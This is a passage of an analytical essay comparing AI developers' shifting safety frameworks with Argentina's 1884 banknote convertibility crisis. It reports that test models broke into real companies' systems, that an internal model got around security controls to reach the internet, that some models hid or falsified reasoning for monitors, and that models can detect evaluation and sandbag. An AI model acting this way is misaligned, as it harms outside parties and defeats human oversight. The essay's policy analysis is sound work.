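Critics were less hostile than one might expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but thought it better to do so openly than to break them quietly later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible public signal of danger and releasing a model despite the commitment would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they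 add that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding without correcting them.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, which would make the change an amendment and mean that the promise to pause was never tested. That is probably right. But Anthropic also says that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, that it could not be sure whether they had passed them, and that it applied the relevant safeguards anyway in those cases. When it is this unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, an outsider can't easily tell whether the policy was amended before or after that happened.

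Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

### OpenAI narrows its list of dangers

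OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The old text covered persuasion (the danger that a model might change people's beliefs on a large scale) and required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have extra training for a particular use. The new text dropped both and added the competitor clause. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

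Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see an update, Fortune (2025) reported. Other critics thought OpenAI was already lowering its standards to release models faster, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company, but raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

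This too was an amendment, and it came shortly before most of the thresholds mattered. OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology by June 2025, and in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

### Did one retreat lead to another?

The order of events suggests that the companies might have influenced one another, since each made its promises easier to relax while the others were doing the same. Anthropic broadened the conditions for relaxing its commitments in October 2024. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in February 2025, and OpenAI added its competitor clause that April. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026.

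But all three were under similar commercial pressure and might have made these changes without watching each other. Anthropic's explanation for giving up its promise also rests on what it expected other companies to do, since its policy says of a one-sided pause that "this situation has not yet arisen". In a repeated game, such an expectation can end cooperation before anyone has cheated.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 retreat to excuse their own, particularly over pausing. No clear sign of this had appeared by December. OpenAI tightened its controls during the summer, although it also announced a rewrite of its framework that could either strengthen or weaken it.

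Companies have also copied each other's stricter promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Imitation seems to have made the promises more common at first and more flexible later.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

During the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of its hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also entered real systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. It judged that the models had been reckless but had not tried to hide what they did. *An AI model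 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

These were serious failures, but they did not clearly breach any safety threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company had not rated this model Critical. It had been monitoring the training and internal use that it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Anthropic's February rewrite had removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. If the report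 is right, those executives failed in a way that none of the company's thresholds covered.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Unlike earlier tests, this one involved a burdensome promise whose condition seemed to have been met. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also told the government that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

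OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Automated monitors now watched every use of Astra with tools. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. This monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered, a real burden for a company that is always short of it.

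OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in with fake targets. Without its usual safeguards, the older model went after them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

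Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and that it warned its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI would probably have needed to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in under any policy, since it says it used the two-week pause to secure its systems. The additional controls on Astra are easier to credit to the framework, because the framework required them and they began when OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical. The threshold therefore appears to have changed what the company did, somewhat to its disadvantage, and OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause to avoid this.

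It was still a fairly gentle test. OpenAI itself decided that Astra might have crossed the line and, 25 days later, that the safeguards were sufficient. The company was unlikely to lose the race because of a few weeks' delay. It also had commercial reasons to be careful, since it regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Buyers presumably prefer a supplier whose models stay out of other people's systems.

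OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. Axios reported that models were approaching or reaching levels that OpenAI had only imagined when it wrote most of the text in 2023. OpenAI was amending its promise while the threshold was being crossed, which is usually suspicious, but the changes it described, such as earlier safeguards and wider monitoring, were stricter than the old rules. OpenAI said they were part of a general tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

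### Rival chief executives call for a slowdown

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts that reached 100 million people within two days, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

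*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to a commentator's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Within about a week, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the leading developers to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He also wanted talks with authoritarian states. He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree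 on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself much harder.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He was writing about agreements between countries, but the argument ought to apply to companies too. If a modest slowdown gives up so little, a leading developer could presumably start one without waiting for the rest. But a lead of a few months over a domestic competitor can be worth a great deal to a company that is about to sell shares, even if a small lead over a foreign rival may be worth little to a country.

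The most concrete promise was Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, with desks, badges and company laptops, whatever others did. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. Evaluators with such access might notice a breach much sooner than the public could, but the promise gives them no power to stop one.

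### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic both held some things back in the following months but also continued their work. The main decisions from August onwards were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Held back or restricted | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Paused Astra work without stricter controls | Other Astra work continued |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Largest training run on hold after a two-week pause in other runs | Smaller training runs |
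| 28 August | OpenAI | Some small experimental runs still on hold | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Advanced cyber abilities for a few testers only | Announced that Astra would be available soon |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Altman said it would delay its stock market listing | Launched products that act more independently, including a personal assistant |
| By 24 November | Anthropic | Had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security | Had listed its shares on the stock market |
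| By 24 November | OpenAI | New safety requirements that could slow releases | Used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems |

Altman said OpenAI would not list until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu reports that the company was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can also put pressure on a company. Delaying a listing is still a sacrifice, and Anthropic did not make it.

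OpenAI appears most often in the table, partly because it published dates for its delays. Anthropic has mentioned one delay without saying which model it affected or how long it lasted. Google appears to have kept up its pace. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that on 18 November the company released its fourth model in seven weeks. A version of Astra ranked above that model in Artificial Analysis's test.

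Each delay came from a single company's own rules or security problems. The September calls for a slower pace had not led to an agreement by early December, when OpenAI's proposal for common limits was still under discussion. The White House accord of 29 September did not cover speed.

### Models that stay inside

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

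Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how common these views are, but neither company disputed the basic picture in its published answer. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

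One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built on them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it could also mean that the companies' promises applied less often. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company could use a model rated High for its own research for months without triggering the release safeguards or breaching the framework.

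Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that it thinks pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and it told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the reports don't commit Anthropic to stop, and its promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations. The danger from internal models is real, since OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face.

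## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

When a bank refused to pay gold, the person holding the note knew at once, because the refusal happened at the bank's counter. If an AI developer breaks a promise about a model that never leaves its own computers, the public may not find out for months. The table lists this difference and several others.

| | Argentina's banks, 1883–1884 | AI developers, to December 2026 |
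|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Probably five banks of issue | Twelve developers with published safety frameworks; six companies in the White House accord |
| To whom | Whoever held one of the bank's notes | Governments and the public, in general terms |
| Law | A statute fixed the peg; each bank chose its own reserves | Mostly voluntary, with some legal duties in California, New York (from 2027) and the EU |
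| How a breach comes to light | A noteholder asks for gold and doesn't get it | Company reports, leaks, outside evaluators |
| Reserve | Gold | Nothing agreed; perhaps money, computing power or a lead over rivals |
| Shock | The foreign payments deficit of 1884 | A rival's advance, or a model more dangerous than expected |
| Cost of leaving | Lost trust, though noteholders and depositors bore most of the loss | Criticism, perhaps lost staff and customers, and some fines |
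| Way back | A date for resumption, which the government postponed | No agreed procedure |

### A note that anyone could present

A noteholder could test the peg by asking a bank to exchange notes for gold, without understanding banking or trusting the directors. The test showed only whether the bank was paying that day, but noteholders could do it themselves instead of relying on the bank that had made the promise. After the banks stopped paying, the gold premium also measured how far the notes had fallen below their promised value in gold.

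A company that sets a safety threshold usually also judges whether it has met it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached a goal on its safety roadmap almost three months early. The goal was to develop an in-house method of getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company built an automated system and compared it with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success. It may well be right, but outsiders cannot test its claim the way a holder of Argentine banknotes could test convertibility, by presenting them for gold.

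Even the wording of the promise can be hard to follow. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. The companies had explained eight of these revisions in some way, but Zhu found that for 64 per cent of the significant changes in those eight, a reader of the explanation would not learn what had changed. In about half of those cases the company mentioned the general type of commitment, and in the rest it mentioned nothing relevant. Changes that weakened a commitment went unidentified more often (70 per cent) than changes that strengthened one (52 per cent).

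For example, the old text of Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research gave a doubling of the earlier rate of progress as an illustration, but the new text refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

Zhu's percentages are approximate. AI models did much of the classifying, no other person checked it independently, and the models disagreed most on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Still, the contrast with 1884 is clear enough, because a bank then could not change the wording of a note it had already issued, although the government could change what that wording was worth.

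No measure yet tracks confidence in AI developers' commitments as the gold premium tracked confidence in the peso. Anthropic's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it might rise on news that the company had dropped an expensive safeguard. Insurance premiums would be a better guide if insurers could inspect developers as closely as the nuclear utilities' insurer could inspect its members. For now, employees may be the closest equivalent to noteholders, because they can see what the company does. Anthropic's published policy prohibits retaliation against staff who report that the company has broken its scaling policy.

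### Who can claim what

Noteholders who insisted on payment received gold, so their self-interest helped enforce convertibility. A member of the public who presses an AI developer to be careful has no comparable individual gain to collect, and neither does a rival developer. Mascellino reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings would at least let them question each other, though they would have no right to demand anything.

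A developer that promises not to start a training run can always keep that promise, whereas a bank without gold cannot pay, however honest its directors are. This removes one of the dangers of 1884, when people who doubted the banks hurried to withdraw their gold and made it harder for the banks to pay everyone else. Doubts about a developer don't reduce its ability to wait. Promises to add safeguards are more like promises to pay gold, because the safeguard may be too expensive or may not exist.

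Ownership also differs. Four of the five banks were at least loosely public, and governments borrowed from banks they owned and then excused those banks from paying. AI developers are private companies with investors who want a return. The state doesn't own them, so it could in principle act as an outside enforcer, but it may not want to, because it also wants its own country's companies to win.

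Developers are better able than the banks were to keep a promise of restraint, but they may have much more to gain by breaking it, and this is the largest difference between the two cases. A bank that suspended convertibility escaped a loss, whereas a developer that goes ahead while others wait may gain a lead, perhaps one that nobody can close. In the repeated game, a large enough chance of such a lead tempts even a patient party to break its promise.

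### Five predictions that could fail

The events of 1884 and 1885 suggest five things that might happen to a shared commitment among AI developers. These are inferences from a single episode, and neither Williams nor della Paolera and Taylor offer them as general rules. The table lists the evidence that would count for and against each one.

| Prediction | Argentine evidence | AI evidence for it | AI evidence against it | Record to early December 2026 |
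|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commitment breaks at one member first | Probable, but from one witness | One developer breaks a shared rule months before the others | Several drop it together, or all keep it | Silent |
| The others carry more and ask for release | Request well documented; extra load probable | Careful developers use competitor clauses or seek exemptions | They keep their safeguards and ask for rules that bind everyone | Disagrees so far |
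| The authorities approve the breach afterwards | Firm | An official body waives a duty that a developer has already failed to meet | It imposes a penalty or insists on the duty | Silent |
| A temporary suspension becomes permanent | Firm for the old par | A developer relaxes a safeguard for a stated time and never restores it | It restores the safeguard on time | Silent |
| The break comes before resources run out | True of one large bank, false of the other | A developer drops a safeguard it can still afford | It keeps the safeguard until it can no longer pay | Agrees weakly |

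The only direct evidence that one Argentine bank broke its commitment before the rest is Buchanan's report about June 1884, which the reserve figures support. Somebody nearly always goes first, so the prediction that one member will break first is informative only if the others keep to the commitment for a while afterwards, as the Banco Nacional seems to have done for about seven months. AI developers have no common threshold yet, so none of them can have been the first to break it.

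The companies' separate policies have loosened more or less together, which is slight evidence the other way. By Zhu's count, six of the seven companies, all but Meta, made at least one revision that weakened more commitments than it strengthened. Overall, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework's binding text. If the 173 new commitments that the companies added also count as changes, the share falls to just under half.

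In the comparison, an institution that keeps its commitment takes on more of the burden when others don't, and then asks to be released. The Banco Nacional's request for help in December 1884 is well documented, but it is less clear that the request came from taking on another bank's share of the demand for gold, partly because the Province's bank petitioned too. The mechanism is also weaker in AI. When one bank refused to pay out gold, people could demand it from another, but a reckless developer doesn't add to the safety work that a careful one has promised. It takes customers from the careful developer, and perhaps researchers.

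The best evidence so far goes against the prediction. Google kept up its pace of releases in autumn 2026, but Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

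Neither company responded by asking for release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would bind every developer, with compulsory risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself. Williams mentions no comparable request from the Banco Nacional, which asked for relief rather than for the other banks to be made to pay. A leading company may profit from rules that burden smaller rivals, but one that wanted only that advantage would have had little reason to delay its own model first.

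Amodei also thinks that good conduct can spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is believable for practices that a job candidate can see and an employer can easily copy. It would be more surprising if it worked for a long pause, and a company that becomes more interested in a practice may still not adopt it.

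**Official approval after the event.** The decrees of January 1885 and the law that followed in October are firm evidence of this in Argentina, but the case may not apply well elsewhere because the government had its own stake in the banks. In AI, officials have had nothing to approve, because no developer has yet clearly breached a safety threshold. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The response was lenient, but it added promises without cancelling any, and the Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile been investigating two of the companies.

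A company can usually amend a voluntary promise, so it doesn't need the government to excuse a breach. The prediction therefore applies mainly to legal duties and to promises made directly to a government. A small test comes on 31 December 2026, the deadline for the companies in the accord to hire outside auditors. If some miss it and the White House then extends it, the sequence would resemble the Argentine one. The politics may change before a larger test arrives. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and notes growing calls for restrictions.

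Argentina's 1885 suspension of gold convertibility was meant to last two years, but the country never returned to the old rate. Britain eventually returned to its old rate, so such suspensions aren't always permanent.

For this prediction, the AI counterpart of a bank's suspension is a developer temporarily setting aside a safeguard, whereas a developer that pauses training is keeping a promise of restraint. No leading developer is known to have set aside a safeguard with a date for restoring it. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it presented the change as a new policy, with no plan to bring the old one back. If it resumes training in January, it will be ending a delay it chose, and will breach a commitment only if it has failed to meet a condition it promised to meet.

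Williams writes that the struggle exhausted the banks' resources. That fits the Banco Nacional, whose vault was almost empty when convertibility broke down, but not the Province's bank, which still held a substantial amount of gold.

The prediction cannot be wrong about a promise not to train, because a developer can always refrain from training. It is more useful for safeguards that consume resources, such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, which used computing power. Anthropic's decision in February partly fits the prediction. The company gave up its promise before it had reached the higher safety levels, and it was not close to bankruptcy, since Basu reports that by September its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But part of what it gave up was a security standard that RAND considered impossible at the time, and more money would not have allowed Anthropic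 to meet it.

### What could replace the noteholder

An independent auditor could do some of what noteholders did. The accord calls for outside auditors, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the standards body that three developers are planning would copy FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA would be hard to match, because the law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency backs it.

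Auditors would have almost no existing practice to build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. It also noted that these frameworks, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no numerical limit on risk. Rost borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who asks whether an overseer can see what someone is doing, make them justify it and impose consequences. An auditor under the accord should be able to do the first and perhaps the second.

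The main objection is that the company can rewrite the standard. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current policy accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. California already requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice calls for them to explain how and why the frameworks changed. Zhu would also make companies list each significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic comes closest, having published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Listing changes takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's good judgement about AI, so it is hard to see a good reason to refuse.

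### What could replace the gold

A reserve must be available when keeping the promise becomes expensive. A developer could post a bond by depositing money with a trustee, which it would lose if it broke the promise. In the example of the two banks, a bank that put a weight of 0.6 on each following period gained 6 by breaking its promise in the crisis and lost future income worth 3. A bond of at least 3, forfeited immediately, would have made the breach unprofitable.

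To deter a leading developer from breaking its commitments, the sum it stood to forfeit would have to be enormous. If a breach could raise OpenAI's valuation of about $1.4 trillion by 5 per cent, the gain would be $70 billion. Someone would also have to decide whether the developer had forfeited the money, which again means judging whether it had crossed a threshold.

A developer could instead set aside cash to cover its expenses during a pause, or computing power that only its safety researchers may use. These reserves are more practical, and they would weaken the excuse that a company lacked the resources to be careful. But cash can't restore a lost lead, even if it replaces lost income, and computing power is easy to reassign when a deadline approaches. The Argentine government similarly let the banks sell their remaining gold in 1885. A reserve is of little use if the people tempted to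 spend it can also approve the spending, so a trustee or a cloud provider would need to control it.

### Agreeing on the way back

Developers could also decide in advance how a company that relaxes a safeguard must restore it. For example, a clause might let a developer match a careless rival for ninety days, then require the old safeguard again unless an outside reviewer confirmed that the rival was still careless. OpenAI's competitor clause has no such provision. A date can affect behaviour even if the promise behind it is doubtful. Della Paolera and Taylor find that Argentina's banks built up their reserves as the promised date for resumption approached, although the government then postponed resumption.

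Anthropic's new waiting period is a modest example of a rule with fixed timing. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit. The 14 days are easy to count, but Anthropic will presumably decide which models the rule covers.

Terms of return are less useful when a breach can't be undone. A bank that had stopped paying out gold could buy more and start again. But a developer that has released a model's weights can't collect every copy, and one that has used a dangerous model to speed up its research can't unlearn the results. Terms of return therefore suit safeguards such as monitoring or restricted access better than they suit decisions to train or release a model.

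### Building the promise into the chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could make a commitment hard to revoke. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would see all data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign its reports and could also destroy the chip.

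The second processor could sign a statement that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce a limit by halting the training. If the limit were 10²⁵ calculations and each chip performed 10¹⁵ a second, ten thousand chips working together would reach it in about twelve days. Each chip would have done only a ten-thousandth of the work, so the processors would need to exchange signed messages and add up their counts.

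The power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner, to a group of states voting together, or to someone in between. The processors might also need new software every three months and block the chip if it didn't arrive. Petrie and colleagues mainly have agreements between states in mind, but a group of companies could presumably use the same design. A developer that had handed over control of the rules could not take it back by amending a document. This design could prevent a breach, which the other substitutes only reveal or punish.

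The main objection is that the technology isn't ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Developers also own many ordinary chips and could train on those. Another problem is that computation is much easier to measure than danger. A rule based on a model's abilities would need tests that a developer couldn't cheat by training the model to do badly. Petrie and colleagues call designing such tests a very difficult open problem.

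Better engineering would not settle who controls updates to the rules. Whoever can change the rules can also lift them, and the developers would know whom to ask for an exemption or a suspension. Argentina's Congress had written the peg into law, but the president suspended it by decree within weeks of the Banco Nacional's request.
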